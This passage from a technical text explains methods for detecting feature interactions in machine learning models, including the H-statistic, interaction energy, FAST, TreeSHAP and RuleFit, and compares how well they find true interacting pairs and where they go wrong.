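Friedman and Popescu proposed the best-known score of this type, the H-statistic. They evaluate the surface at the pairs of values that occur in the data instead of on a grid, and subtract each feature's partial dependence instead of row and column means. They then divide the sum of the squared remainders by the sum of squares of the zero-centred surface.

On a grid, let Δ be the interaction energy and M the main-effect energy, which is the variance of the row means plus the variance of the column means. Then

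H² = Δ / (M + Δ).

In the table above, M is 22.2 + 277.8 = 300 and H² is 88.9/388.9, or 0.23, so about a quarter of the variation in the joint surface is not additive. Friedman and Popescu also define a version of H² for three features.

H² is easy to read because it always lies between 0 and 1 when computed on a grid. But it describes the shape of a surface, not its size. Friedman and Popescu warned that an interaction can be highly significant and still have little influence on the model's predictions.

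### How the division reverses a ranking

Gao and Sun show the consequence with a model of four independent features, each equal to −1 or 1 with the same probability:

F(x) = 10x₁ + x₁x₂ + εx₃x₄.

The true function is the first two terms. The third is a small fitting error, and ε is a tiny number such as 0.001.

The surface for x₁ and x₂ is 10x₁ + x₁x₂, because the third term averages to zero. For x₃ and x₄, the first two terms average to zero and leave εx₃x₄.

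| Pair | Main-effect energy M | Interaction energy Δ | H² |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ (true) | 100 | 1 | 1/101 |
| x₃, x₄ (spurious) | 0 | ε² | 1 |

H² is 1, the highest possible score, for the spurious pair and about 0.01 for the true pair. With ε = 0.001, the spurious pair has a millionth of the true pair's energy. Improving the model to shrink ε does not help, because the spurious pair's H² stays at 1 unless ε is exactly zero.

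To find the exact condition for a reversal, divide the top and bottom of the formula by Δ:

H² = 1 / (1 + M/Δ).

H² therefore ranks pairs only by the ratio M/Δ, from smallest to largest. It ranks a pair with more interaction energy below a pair with less exactly when the first pair has the larger ratio. In the example, the ratios are 100 and 0. If all pairs had the same main-effect energy, the two scores would always give the same order.

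Removing 10x₁ from the model would raise the true pair's H² from 1/101 to 1 without changing the interaction x₁x₂. The pair's energy would stay at 1, because adding or removing any function of a single feature leaves every pair's energy unchanged.

For analysts who want only influential interactions, Friedman and Popescu suggested dividing by the variance of the model's predictions instead of the variance of the pair's surface. That denominator is the same for every pair, so the ranking depends only on the numerator, as it does with energy. The original H² is still useful for judging whether two separate curves describe a single pair's joint effect well enough.

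### Energy and H² on functions with known interactions

Gao and Sun compared these scores on twelve simulated functions with known interacting pairs, using 10,000 rows and 32 repetitions. They trained XGBoost models and neural networks, and computed all the scores for each model type on the same fitted models. Recall@15 is the share of the true pairs that a score ranks in its top 15.

| Score | Model | Recall@15 | Average precision |
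|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction energy | XGBoost | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| TreeSHAP | XGBoost | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| H² | XGBoost | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Interaction energy | Neural network | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Hessians | Neural network | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | Neural network | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Energy and H² were computed from the same surfaces, so the division in H² alone accounts for the gap between 0.88 and 0.48. The hstats package, a separate R implementation of the H-statistic, scored 0.46.

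The errors resemble those in the four-feature example. Of the false pairs in the top 15 ranked by H², 88% joined two features that had no effect on the outcome. In one run with 435 pairs, the ten true pairs had the ten largest energies, but only five of them were in the top 15 by H². The other ten were pairs of irrelevant features, with energies four to five orders of magnitude below that of the weakest true pair.

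Gao and Sun also compared each true pair with each false pair from the same run. Energy ranked the true pair higher in 99.4% of these comparisons, while H² ranked the false pair higher in 7.5%. In a run with 425 false pairs, that 7.5% error rate puts about 30 false pairs above a typical true pair, so the true pair falls outside the top 15.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to H², because Friedman and Popescu advise computing it only for features that matter to the model, which would exclude most pairs of irrelevant features. Following this advice would not help true pairs whose features have strong main effects. In the reversed comparisons, the median M/Δ was 736 for the true pair and 103 for the false one.

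Energy can miss an interaction that raises predictions in one subgroup and lowers them in another, because partial dependence is an average and the opposing effects can cancel out.

### Scores that need access to the model's internals

The other three scores in the table need more than predictions. Neural Interaction Detection uses the weights of a feedforward network, in which each layer passes its output only to the next. As Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) explain in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, two features can interact only if their signals meet at some hidden unit. For each unit in the first layer, the method takes the smaller of the two features' absolute weights, which is zero if either feature has no connection to the unit. It multiplies this by the total absolute weight of the paths from the unit to the output, and sums over all units. On ten test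 functions, the average area under the ROC curve was 0.92, compared with 0.87 for Grove and 0.76 for the H-statistic. The method requires all the weights and, ideally, control over training. A plain network can mix main effects into shared units, which then look like interactions, so Tsang and colleagues penalise large weights and add a small side network for each feature to absorb its main effect. On one function, the side networks raised the area from 0.85 to 0.996. On another, they learned an interaction as separate curves, and the area fell from 0.98 to 0.70.

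Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced, uses second derivatives. It scores a pair for one row x relative to a baseline row x′, such as a row of zeros:

Γⱼₖ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)(xₖ − x′ₖ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²F(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xⱼ∂xₖ dα dβ.

Integrated Hessians averages the mixed second derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the row. The average matters because a network can be flat at the data points and bend only between them. For example, if a network gives a high output when exactly one of two switches is on, its second derivatives are zero at all four settings of the switches. Evaluating them only at those settings would miss the interaction, but the path also passes through the regions where the network bends. The scores for all pairs, including each feature paired with itself, add up to the difference between the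 predictions for the row and the baseline. The method works for any network architecture, but the model must be differentiable and its gradients accessible. Networks built from ReLU units are piecewise linear and have no useful second derivatives, so Janizek and colleagues replace these units with a smooth approximation, without retraining. The analyst also has to choose a baseline or average over several.

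TreeSHAP computes exact interaction values for tree ensembles. A feature's SHAP value is the average change in the expected prediction when the feature's value becomes known, over every order in which the features could become known. The interaction value of xⱼ and xₖ is half the difference between the SHAP value of xⱼ when xₖ is known and when it is unknown. To compute these values, TreeSHAP needs access to the trees' thresholds, their leaf values and the number of training rows that reached each node. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by those row counts. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), which introduced the algorithm, estimates that methods using only predictions would have needed over three years of processor time to get stable interaction values in its kidney-disease experiments. Even with access to the trees, *GPUTreeShap* (2020) reports,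 computing interaction values takes much more time and memory than training the trees.

Integrated Hessians and TreeSHAP score pairs separately for each prediction, so ranking pairs for a whole dataset requires averaging the absolute scores over rows. The per-row scores also show for which rows a pair matters, which a single energy value cannot. For ranking alone, Gao and Sun's comparison gives no reason to prefer these methods, since energy ranked pairs as well using only the model's predictions.

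A pairwise score doesn't explain how the features combine, either. Oh gives the example of an OR function with both inputs on and an AND function with one input off. The pair has the same Shapley interaction value in both cases, although in the OR function one input makes the other redundant, while in the AND function the input that is off keeps the other from having an effect. To tell such cases apart, the analyst has to look at the surface itself.

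### Predictions for rows that do not exist

The grid contains every combination of the two features' values, including combinations that never occur in the data. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) object to partial dependence and related methods that permute columns because they rely on such combinations. If a model includes sex and pregnancy status, permuting pregnancy status requires predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so those predictions reflect how the learning algorithm extrapolates.

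They demonstrated the problem with a target that equals x₁ plus a little noise. A second feature, x₂, has no effect on the target but is correlated with x₁ at 0.9. They trained random forests on 200 rows and averaged them. Where there were data, the predictions followed x₁ alone. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, the predictions also changed with x₂, because some trees reach those corners through splits on x₂. The effect of x₂ therefore depends on x₁, so the model has an interaction that the target doesn't. Neural networks trained on the same kind of data gave different predictions from one another in those corners.

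The same extrapolation distorts rankings of single features. In a simulation with ten features, Hooker and Mentch gave x₁ to x₅ equal effects and set the correlation between x₁ and x₂ to 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked these two above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above a feature with a 20% larger effect. Linear models, which extrapolate correctly when the true relationship is linear, ranked the features in the right order.

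The problem can be worse for pairs, because when features are correlated, different models can fit the data equally well. Friedman and Popescu point out that a model can represent a curved effect of one feature as an interaction with another feature that closely tracks it. Suppose that x₂ is almost equal to x₁, and both range evenly from −1 to 1. Then x₁² and x₁x₂ give nearly the same prediction for every row, but on the grid the energy of the pair is 0 for the first function and 1/9 for the second. The pair's score therefore depends on which form the algorithm happened to learn, and the difference comes entirely from grid cells without data.

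One reply is that the queries are appropriate for someone who wants to know what the model does. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that setting a feature to a value is an intervention on the model's input, so the other features should keep their overall distribution. Using their distribution among rows with that value would attribute importance to features that the model ignores. Chen and colleagues found with body mass index that the two distributions are suited to different questions. This argument supports using partial dependence to audit a model, though an auditor may still care little about interactions that affect no actual person. It is a weak defence for an analyst who uses the model to learn about the world.

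Another approach is to keep the queries close to the data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeats Hooker's test case with unrestricted and restricted permutations. Unrestricted permutations inflated the importance of the correlated features for random forests, but for linear models and neural networks the values stayed close to those for uncorrelated features, so the inflation depends on the learning algorithm. Restricted permutations gave lower values. Restrictions are harder to apply to partial dependence. Hooker and Mentch warn that averaging each row's curve only over the values plausible for that row could attribute the effect of x₂ to x₁, because different rows would contribute to different parts of the averaged curve.

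The same objection applies to scores computed from a model's internals. Integrated Hessians follows a path from a baseline to the row being explained, and the points on that path may be far from any real row. Neural Interaction Detection uses only the model's weights, so it takes no account of where the data are. TreeSHAP with row counts gives little weight to branches that few training rows took, but a second version, also in *Explainable AI for Trees*, compares each row with a set of background rows and mixes their feature values, which can create combinations that don't exist in the data.

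Gao and Sun acknowledge that energy can come from extrapolation. They filter out some of it by requiring a second model, trained on other rows, to reproduce the pattern, but this misses cases where the algorithm extrapolates the same way both times. A simpler check is to count the rows in each cell to see whether the energy lies in cells with data. In their French insurance example, one cell, new cars of brand B12, holds 64% of the energy for the pair of vehicle age and brand. B12 cars are 64% of all new cars in the portfolio, so that interaction isn't a product of extrapolation.

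### The contrast with FAST

FAST computes its scores only from the residuals of observed rows, so an empty quadrant adds nothing and no predictions on made-up rows are needed. On the energy grid, a cell's weight depends on how common each of its two values is separately, so an empty cell can count as much as a full one. Hooker and Mentch recommend additive models, including those of Lou and colleagues, partly because fitting them to the data or to a black box's predictions on real rows avoids extrapolation.

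The two approaches also treat the x₁² and x₁x₂ example differently. The additive model behind FAST's residuals can fit either function almost perfectly using x₁ alone, which leaves almost nothing in the residuals, so the pair scores near zero whichever function is the true one. FAST thus defaults to the explanation without an interaction when the data cannot distinguish the two. That is sensible for someone studying the data, but it can hide from an auditor an interaction that the model does contain and that will affect its predictions on new rows where x₁ and x₂ differ.

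Energy measures finely patterned interactions better than FAST does. FAST captured only 11% of the variation in the 4-by-4 checkerboard of +2 and −2. A grid of 12 quantiles per feature puts three points in each band of the checkerboard, so energy captures all of the variation. Its value is 4, the same as for a 2-by-2 checkerboard with the same values. This works only if the trained model has learned the pattern, because energy is computed from the model's predictions.

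## Extracting rules with RuleFit

FAST scores every pair of features, including pairs unrelated to the outcome. RuleFit considers only the combinations that decision trees pick while learning to predict the outcome, and a combination can contain more than two features. Friedman and Popescu give an example rule that is true for people who are aged 18 to 33, are single or live with a partner without being married, and rent their home. When the rule is true, the odds are higher that the person goes to bars and night clubs.

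### The procedure

RuleFit has five steps:

1. Grow several hundred small trees of random size, each on a random subsample of the rows.
2. Turn every node of every tree, except the root, into a rule.
3. Add each original feature as a linear term.
4. Fit a lasso regression of the outcome on all the rules and linear terms.
5. Rank the terms with nonzero coefficients by importance.

In step 1, RuleFit grows the trees by boosting and adds one hundredth of each tree's output to the running prediction. With 5,000 rows, it fits each tree to a subsample of 524. Small subsamples make the trees differ more from one another, which gives the lasso a wider choice of rules.

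The number of end nodes in a tree is

t = 2 + ⌊γ⌋,

where γ is a random draw from an exponential distribution with mean L̄ − 2 and the brackets mean rounding down. The analyst chooses L̄, the nominal average size, and Friedman and Popescu use 4. About 39% of the trees then have two end nodes, 24% have three and 37% have four or more.

Tree size limits the interactions that RuleFit can find. A tree with two end nodes makes a single cut, so its rules use only one feature, and setting L̄ to 2 produces an additive model. An interaction of order three requires rules with at least three features, which only trees with four or more end nodes can produce. But for a given number of rules, larger trees produce more long rules and fewer short ones, which are better at fitting main effects and simple interactions. RuleFit varies tree size at random to balance long and short rules.

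For step 2, take a tree that first asks whether a car is new and then, for new cars, whether the brand is B12. It has three end nodes and yields four rules: "new", "not new", "new and B12", and "new and not B12". In general, a tree with t end nodes yields 2(t − 1) rules, so the total over M trees is

K = Σₘ 2(tₘ − 1).

A set of 333 trees with an average of four end nodes yields about 2,000 rules. Many are redundant. In the example, "new" equals the sum of the last two rules, and "not new" is its complement.

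Because rules are flat, they can approximate a straight line only as a staircase, which can take many steps. In step 3, RuleFit therefore includes the features themselves as linear terms, after replacing the most extreme 2.5% of values at each end with the nearest remaining value. Friedman and Popescu tested the combination on a function with a curved effect of five features and straight-line effects of 30 others. Rules alone predicted better than linear terms alone, and the two together predicted best.

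Step 4 chooses the coefficients aₖ of the rules rₖ and bⱼ of the linear terms lⱼ to minimise

Σᵢ Loss(yᵢ, a₀ + Σₖ aₖrₖ(xᵢ) + Σⱼ bⱼlⱼ(xᵢ)) + λ(Σₖ|aₖ| + Σⱼ|bⱼ|).

Each rule is a column of ones and zeros, and its support s is the share of ones. Analysts often rescale all columns to the same spread before fitting a lasso, but Friedman and Popescu deliberately leave the rules unscaled. To have the same overall effect on the predictions, a rule that is true for 1% of rows needs a coefficient five times as large as a rule that is true for half of them, so its penalty is also five times as large. This discourages rules that rely on only a few rows. The lasso typically sets 80% to 90% of all coefficients to zero.

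In step 5, the importance of a rule is

Iₖ = |aₖ| · √(sₖ(1 − sₖ)).

The square root is the standard deviation of the rule's column, so the formula measures how much the rule moves predictions across the data. For a given coefficient, importance is highest when the rule is true for half the rows. A rule and its complement have the same importance, as they should, since replacing one with the other only flips the sign of the coefficient and shifts the intercept. For a linear term, importance is the absolute coefficient times the standard deviation of the feature.

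### Six rules from artificial data

Friedman and Popescu demonstrate the output on 5,000 rows with 100 features, each taking ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 0.9. Only eight features affect the outcome, through the function

F(x) = 9 exp(−3[(1 − x₁)² + (1 − x₂)² + (1 − x₃)²]) − 0.8 exp(−2(x₄ − x₅)) + 2 sin²(πx₆) − 2.5(x₇ − x₈).

There is an interaction among x₁, x₂ and x₃ and another between x₄ and x₅, while x₆, x₇ and x₈ act alone. The noise has half the standard deviation of the function. RuleFit kept 351 terms, and these are the six most important, with the top one scaled to 100:

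| Importance | Coefficient | Support | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.25 ≤ x₆ < 0.75 |
| 99 | 0.79 | 0.15 | x₁ ≥ 0.35 and x₂ ≥ 0.45 and x₃ ≥ 0.45 |
| 83 | −0.81 | | linear: x₇ |
| 63 | 0.61 | | linear: x₈ |
| 61 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.35 ≤ x₆ < 0.85 |
| 58 | −0.38 | 0.25 | x₄ < 0.35 and x₅ ≥ 0.45 |

The formula gives an importance of 0.57 × √(0.49 × 0.51) = 0.285 for the first rule and 0.79 × √(0.15 × 0.85) = 0.282 for the second. The second rule has the larger coefficient but applies to fewer rows.

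The six terms describe the function well. Predictions are higher when x₆ is in the middle of its range and when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all high, and lower when x₄ is low and x₅ is high. None of the 92 irrelevant features appears. (The last row probably contains a misprint, since cuts at 0.35 and 0.45 would give a support of 0.20.)

The top terms give the right features and directions but not the right effect sizes, because the other 345 terms matter too. For example, the true slope of x₇ is −2.5, but its linear term has a coefficient of only −0.81. The full model is accurate, so most of the effect must be in rules that cut on x₇. On a scale where always predicting the median scores 1, the full model's error against the true function was 0.18, compared with 0.43 for an additive model limited to single-feature rules and 0.58 for linear terms alone. Allowing interactions therefore cut the additive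 model's error by 58%.

### Accuracy

To test predictions more broadly, Friedman and Popescu generated 100 random functions of 40 features and drew 10,000 rows from each, with as much noise as signal. They compared RuleFit with ordinary boosting and with a method that uses lasso to reweight whole boosted trees. All three used 500 trees with six leaves, which gave RuleFit 5,000 candidate rules.

RuleFit had a slightly lower average error than the other two methods, and it was the best or close to it on all but about five of the 100 datasets. When Friedman and Popescu split the outcomes into two classes at the median, RuleFit was best on almost every dataset. A version with only 200 trees was also more accurate than both other methods at classification, though less accurate than the reweighted trees on the numeric outcomes. Turning trees into rules therefore did not reduce accuracy here, but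 a typical model still had about 500 rules, with about a tenth of the coefficients nonzero.

Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, found similar results with smaller models when comparing six methods on 40 classification datasets, 24 of them real. RuleFit's average area under the ROC curve was 0.912, compared with 0.919 for the EBM and 0.917 for XGBoost. RuleFit used 131 terms on average and the EBM used 3,273 table entries. These counts make RuleFit look slightly simpler than it is, because a typical rule had three or four conditions to read. RuleFit was also the slowest to tune, at 126 seconds per training set against 21 for the EBM.

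### Why a rule with two features does not prove an interaction

Suppose a model contains two rules:

- x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0, with coefficient 2;
- x₁ > 0 and x₂ ≤ 0, with coefficient 2.

Together, the two rules produce an effect of x₁ alone, even though both include x₂. Every row with x₁ above 0 satisfies exactly one of them, so its prediction rises by 2 whatever the value of x₂.

| | x₂ ≤ 0 | x₂ > 0 |
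|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ > 0 | 2 | 2 |

Such pairs arise when a tree cuts on x₂ first and then on x₁ in both branches. That tree never produces "x₁ > 0" as a separate rule. If another tree does, the lasso selects that rule instead of the pair, because one coefficient of 2 gives the same predictions as two coefficients of 2 at half the penalty. But the other trees are fitted to different subsamples and often cut x₁ at a slightly different value, so there may be no exact replacement.

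When all the rules for a pair use the same two cuts, we can test for an interaction by adding the coefficients of the high–high and low–low rules and subtracting those of the high–low and low–high rules. The features interact unless the result is zero. Rules that use only one of the features don't count. In the example, the result is 2 − 2 = 0, so there is no interaction. If the second coefficient were 3, the result would be −1, because x₁ would add 2 when x₂ is high and 3 when it is low.

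Real rule lists are messier because their cuts differ. If the second rule used x₂ ≤ 0.1 instead of x₂ ≤ 0, rows with x₂ between 0 and 0.1 would satisfy both rules and gain 4. The model would then technically contain an interaction, but it would affect only a narrow strip of the data and come from where two trees happened to cut.

Friedman and Popescu point out that a model can contain an interaction only if some rule includes all the features involved. They warn that such a rule does not guarantee an interaction, because other rules can reduce or cancel it, so one has to analyse the complete model instead of its individual rules. The rule list is still useful for excluding interactions during an audit, since two features x₁ and x₂ do not interact in the model if no surviving rule includes both.

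Correlated features can also produce misleading rules, because a tree that has already cut on x₁ can refine the same effect by cutting on a feature strongly correlated with x₁. To discourage this, Friedman and Popescu multiply the estimated gain from a cut by a factor κ greater than 1 if the path already contains that feature. They recommend the largest κ that does not worsen predictions on held-out data. This makes correlated features less likely to appear in the same rule, but they can still enter the model through separate rules.

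Counting rules, or paths through trees, doesn't solve the problem either. Lou and colleagues tried this before settling on FAST. They first fitted an additive model and grew trees on its residuals, so that main effects would not dominate the counts. They then looked for features that shared a path more often than their separate frequencies would predict. The counts still matched true interactions poorly, and their best tree-based method was less accurate than FAST and considerably slower.

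### What greedy trees miss

RuleFit can only keep rules that come from its trees, which are grown one cut at a time. At each node, the algorithm makes the cut that reduces the error most, regardless of what later cuts might add. This works for most interactions because the features also have main effects, which lead the algorithm to cut on one of them first. All five interacting features in the artificial data have main effects.

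In a 2-by-2 checkerboard, a cut on x₁ or x₂ alone leaves equal amounts of positive and negative residual on each side, so the error does not fall. In a finite sample, the tree therefore makes its first cut on whichever feature looks slightly useful by chance. FAST tries cuts on both features together, which removes all the error.

A tree can still produce the right rule by chance, because once it has cut on x₁ anywhere, a second cut on x₂ reduces the error. If 50 features are equally likely to receive the first cut, x₁ or x₂ receives it in 4% of trees. With L̄ at 4, about 61% of trees make a second cut, so roughly eight of 333 trees could produce the right rule. The number is lower when other features have strong main effects, because those features receive most of the first cuts.

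Krishnamoorthy's benchmark includes a dataset of this kind, with two interacting pairs among 100 features and little signal in any feature alone. On this dataset, RuleFit's area under the curve was 0.878 and XGBoost's was 0.881, while the EBM, which chooses its pairs with FAST, reached 0.956. The EBM's result suggests that FAST does not share the tendency to overlook pairs without main effects, although Krishnamoorthy argues that it should. The formula for FAST's score also suggests this, because the score depends only on the residuals left after main effects.

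Boley, Teshuva and colleagues (2021), in *Better Short than Greedy*, studied a noisy version of the checkerboard. They drew each feature from around a centre of −1 or +1 and set the outcome to the product of the centres. Greedy cuts gave a poor partition even with two features. As the product included more features, greedy rules fell to the level of random guessing. Using many more rules improved the results, but adding data did not.

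To remedy this, they search for the best complete rule at each boosting step. The search skips any branch in which even the most favourable selection of rows could not beat the best rule so far. In a test on used-car prices, it found a rule combining engine power with year of construction third, whereas greedy search found it fifth. Across 24 datasets and models of one to ten rules, the full search predicted better than greedy boosting, which in turn predicted better than RuleFit. The full search took less than two hours on every dataset.

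The comparison puts RuleFit at a disadvantage because getting down to ten rules requires a large λ, which also shrinks the coefficients of the rules that remain. On the used-car data, RuleFit explained 27% of the variance on average with up to ten rules and 96% with 283, so its weakness is mostly in short lists. However, a longer list does not help it find the hidden pairs if no tree produced the right rule.

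### From rules to a ranking of interactions

Programs that carry the name RuleFit differ in what they report, and only one of the three below measures interactions.

Friedman and Popescu's original software computes the H-statistic on the fitted model. It first measures how strongly each important feature interacts with all the others together, then with each one separately. On the artificial data, it correctly found that x₁ interacts with x₂ and x₃, that x₄ interacts only with x₅, and that x₆, x₇ and x₈ have no interactions. The H-statistic avoids the problem of cancelling rules because partial dependence sums all the model's terms. But its ranking has the weakness that Gao and Sun found in H² and was less accurate than FAST's in the experiments of Lou and colleagues.

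The Python package imodels provides another version, which Jia and colleagues used as a baseline, ranking its rules by support. Support measures how many rows a rule covers, not the size of its effect. In the table of six terms, ranking by support would put the rule for x₄ and x₅ (0.25) above the rule for x₁, x₂ and x₃ (0.15), although the second has 1.7 times the importance. Support also favours short rules, because adding a condition cannot increase the number of rows that satisfy a rule. A poor result for this ranking therefore doesn't necessarily mean that RuleFit performs poorly.

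The documentation of *xrf*, an R package that grows its trees with XGBoost, shows a list of coefficients but no interaction score. The list is hard to read when rules overlap. In a census example with capital gain as the only feature, readers have to add up at least seven coefficients to get the effect of any value. The de-overlapping option rewrites the rules so that exactly one applies to each row, and readers can then look up the effect directly. According to the documentation, the list may still be too long to interpret with deeper trees.

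The scale on which the rules add up also differs. For yes-or-no outcomes, Friedman and Popescu code the classes as −1 and 1 and use a squared-error loss, so their rules add up on a scale close to probability. The census example in *xrf* uses a logistic lasso, so its rules add up in log-odds. Two features can interact on one scale but not on the other.

An analyst can compute the interaction energy of each pair of features from the model's predictions, whichever program fits the model. For a rule list, the analyst can compute the partial dependence surface directly from the rules, without thousands of new predictions per cell. Where two features meet a rule's conditions on them, the rule's partial dependence on those features is its coefficient times the share of rows that meet its other conditions, and elsewhere it is zero. In the artificial data, half of the rows have x₃ ≥ 0.45, so the rule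 with coefficient 0.79 adds 0.395 to the surface for x₁ and x₂ when x₁ ≥ 0.35 and x₂ ≥ 0.45. Adding up all the rules and linear terms gives the complete surface.

### Rule lists that change between runs

Because step 1 uses random subsamples, RuleFit can return a different list each time, even on the same data. In *SIRUS* (2019), two runs of RuleFit on SECOM, a semiconductor manufacturing dataset, gave long lists that differed considerably. The paper's own algorithm, also called SIRUS, returned the same six rules both times and predicted equally well. Fixing the random seed would make RuleFit's list repeatable, but the choice among possible lists would still be arbitrary.

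RuleFit's rule lists also change with the data. Jia and colleagues found that the interactions it selects vary with the sample size. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) measures stability as the average share of rules that two models trained on different cross-validation folds have in common, and identifies the lasso as the main cause of RuleFit's instability. The candidate rules include many near-copies, such as x₆ < 0.75 and x₆ < 0.74, and slightly different data can lead the lasso to keep a different one.

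SIRUS avoids the problem by selecting rules for how often they recur across the trees of a random forest. Other methods build on the same idea:

- *MOSS* (2025) describes stability selection, which refits the rules on many resampled datasets and keeps those that appear in a large enough share of them. It reformulates the selection as an optimisation problem for a fixed number of rules, since people can read at most 15 to 20.
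- *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* scores each rule by how many of its cuts recur elsewhere in the forest, and weighs this against predictive power.
- *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) works on the trees instead. Each tree trains on simulated outcomes, drawn afresh with random noise, which makes the resulting rules less erratic.

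A rule that recurs across resamples is stable, but that doesn't establish an interaction. A rule that uses two features with strong main effects can recur in every resample, and the cancelling pair shows why it may still contain no interaction.

Other work aims at shorter lists. Nalenz and Villani (2017), in *Tree ensembles with rule structured horseshoe regularization*, replace the lasso with a Bayesian prior that shrinks weak terms heavily and leaves strong ones almost untouched. The lasso shrinks both. The scale of the prior for a rule with support s and l conditions is

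A = 2 min(s, 1 − s) / l²

in the default settings. A one-condition rule that is true for half the rows has A = 1, while the rule for x₁, x₂ and x₃ in the table would have A = 0.3/9 = 0.03. The prior thus favours simple explanations, although strong evidence can override it.

In a simulation with 1,000 rows and an outcome that was purely linear in five of 100 features, RuleFit's five coefficients were off by a total of 1.05, compared with 0.28 for the new method, HorseRule. RuleFit had shrunk the linear terms too much and made up the difference with rules, which is another way for rules to appear without an interaction. On 16 real datasets, the error of a tuned HorseRule was on average 3.5% above that of the best method for each dataset, compared with 18% for RuleFit. But in the census example from *xrf*, an untuned HorseRule had an area under the curve of 0.892, no better than a plain lasso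 without rules, while *xrf* reached 0.924.

*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) presents a method that selects 10 to 25 rules from boosted trees and can shorten a rule by dropping its last conditions, which RuleFit cannot do. With that many rules, it predicted better than RuleFit, and the gap grew with tree depth. Dropping conditions also helps find interactions, because a feature that adds nothing no longer stays in a rule just because a tree split on it.

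Some methods return an ordered list of rules instead of a sum. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) describes inTrees, which collects rules from a random forest, removes redundant conditions, and repeatedly picks the rule with the lowest error on the rows not yet covered. The first rule that a row satisfies determines its prediction, which may not match the forest's. Interactions are also harder to find in a list than in a sum. Each rule applies only where all earlier rules are false, so features in different rules can interact even if no rule contains both.

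The instability of a rule list matters less than it seems when the goal is to find interactions. Two lists with different cuts can add up to nearly the same function, in which case each feature pair has nearly the same partial dependence in both. Comparing the pairs' interaction energies over several runs is therefore more informative than comparing the rules. A pair that scores high in one run and near zero in the next is unreliable, even if its rule looks plausible.

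## Telling real interactions from false ones and deciding how many to keep

Ranking feature pairs does not show how many of the interactions are real. For 50 features, FAST, interaction energy and the H-statistic each produce 1,225 scores, one per pair, with no cutoff between real and false interactions. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that there are no agreed thresholds for calling an H-statistic strong, moderate or weak.

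Analysts often pick a cutoff by eye. In *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021) predicted cervical cancer with boosted trees. They looked at a histogram of the H-statistics and chose to keep the eight pairs that scored above 0.08. One of these pairs, the number of past sexually transmitted diseases and the number of sexual partners, had a flat surface with no sign of an interaction.

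### Why almost every pair scores above zero

Suppose an outcome has no interactions and the additive model fits it perfectly, so the residuals are pure noise with variance σ². The means of the four quadrants will still differ a little by chance. If the cut on each feature is fixed in advance, FAST's reduction in squared error for a pair averages about σ². The largest of 1,225 such scores would be about 12σ², and it rises further because FAST tries many cuts for each pair. The top-ranked pairs therefore look strong next to the rest even though none of them is a real interaction.

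Trained models fit noise as well as real interactions. In one of Gao and Sun's XGBoost models, only ten of the 435 feature pairs truly interacted, but the model treated just 71 pairs as additive. The other 354 false pairs had some interaction energy, mostly very little.

The learning algorithm can also create false interactions, even without noise. Let x₁ and x₂ each be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let the true function be ax₁ + bx₂. A tree with three end nodes may split on x₁ and then split on x₂ only where x₁ = 1. It predicts a + b or a − b when x₁ = 1, and −a when x₁ = −1. The effect of x₂ is therefore 2b when x₁ = 1 and zero when x₁ = −1, so the tree contains the interaction (b/2)x₁x₂. An algorithm that grows such trees makes the same mistake on every sample, so collecting new data does not expose it. Later trees in a boosted model can correct most of the error, but a small interaction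 may remain.

### Correlated features

Correlation between features makes false pairs look much stronger than noise does. Suppose the outcome contains the product x₀x₁ of two independent, normally distributed features, and x₂ is a noisy copy of x₀ with a correlation of 0.9. The product x₂x₁ then has a correlation of 0.9 with x₀x₁ and explains 81% of its variance. If x₃ copies x₁ equally well, x₂x₃ explains 66%. FAST scores each pair separately, so one real interaction puts four pairs near the top of its list, including three false ones. Another real interaction with half the true pair's score would rank below all four.

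Lou and colleagues tested whether a GA2M can tell true pairs from false ones when features are correlated. They reused their test function, which has eleven true pairs and does not depend on x₆, and set the correlation between x₆ and x₁ to 0.5 in one dataset and 0.95 in another. They gave FAST's top 20 of the 45 pairs to a GA2M and tracked the weight of each pair term, which is the standard deviation of its function, during boosting. At the high correlation, FAST can include the false pair (x₂, x₆) because it is a proxy for (x₁, x₂), but the weight of that pair fell quickly.

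Boosting fits all the pair terms together, so the proxy has little left to explain once the term for (x₁, x₂) has captured the interaction. This supports InterpretML's advice to start with extra pairs and drop the weak ones. But the approach works only if the true pair is in the model. If x₁ were missing from the data, the proxy would keep its weight. Lou and colleagues also give no minimum weight for keeping a pair, so the analyst has to choose a cutoff.

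Correlation can also produce false interactions between the correlated features themselves. Inglis and colleagues found high H-statistics among the numbers of applications, acceptances and full-time undergraduates in a model of college enrolment. They judged these interactions likely to be spurious because the features are strongly correlated and their joint surfaces looked additive.

In RuleFit, Friedman and Popescu handle this case with a factor κ that encourages trees to split again on a feature already used. With κ at 1.1, a second split on x₁ that reduces the error by 100 counts as 110, so it is chosen over a split on a near-copy of x₁ that reduces the error by 105. A split on a feature that truly interacts with x₁ might reduce the error by 200 and would still be chosen. If κ is too large, it also keeps out genuine interactions.

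The incentive does not remove proxy pairs. A tree that splits on x₂, the copy of x₀, and then on x₁ uses two unrelated features, and nothing discourages that rule. Once a tree has split on the copy, the incentive even favours splitting on it again over switching to the original.

### Stopping when predictions stop improving

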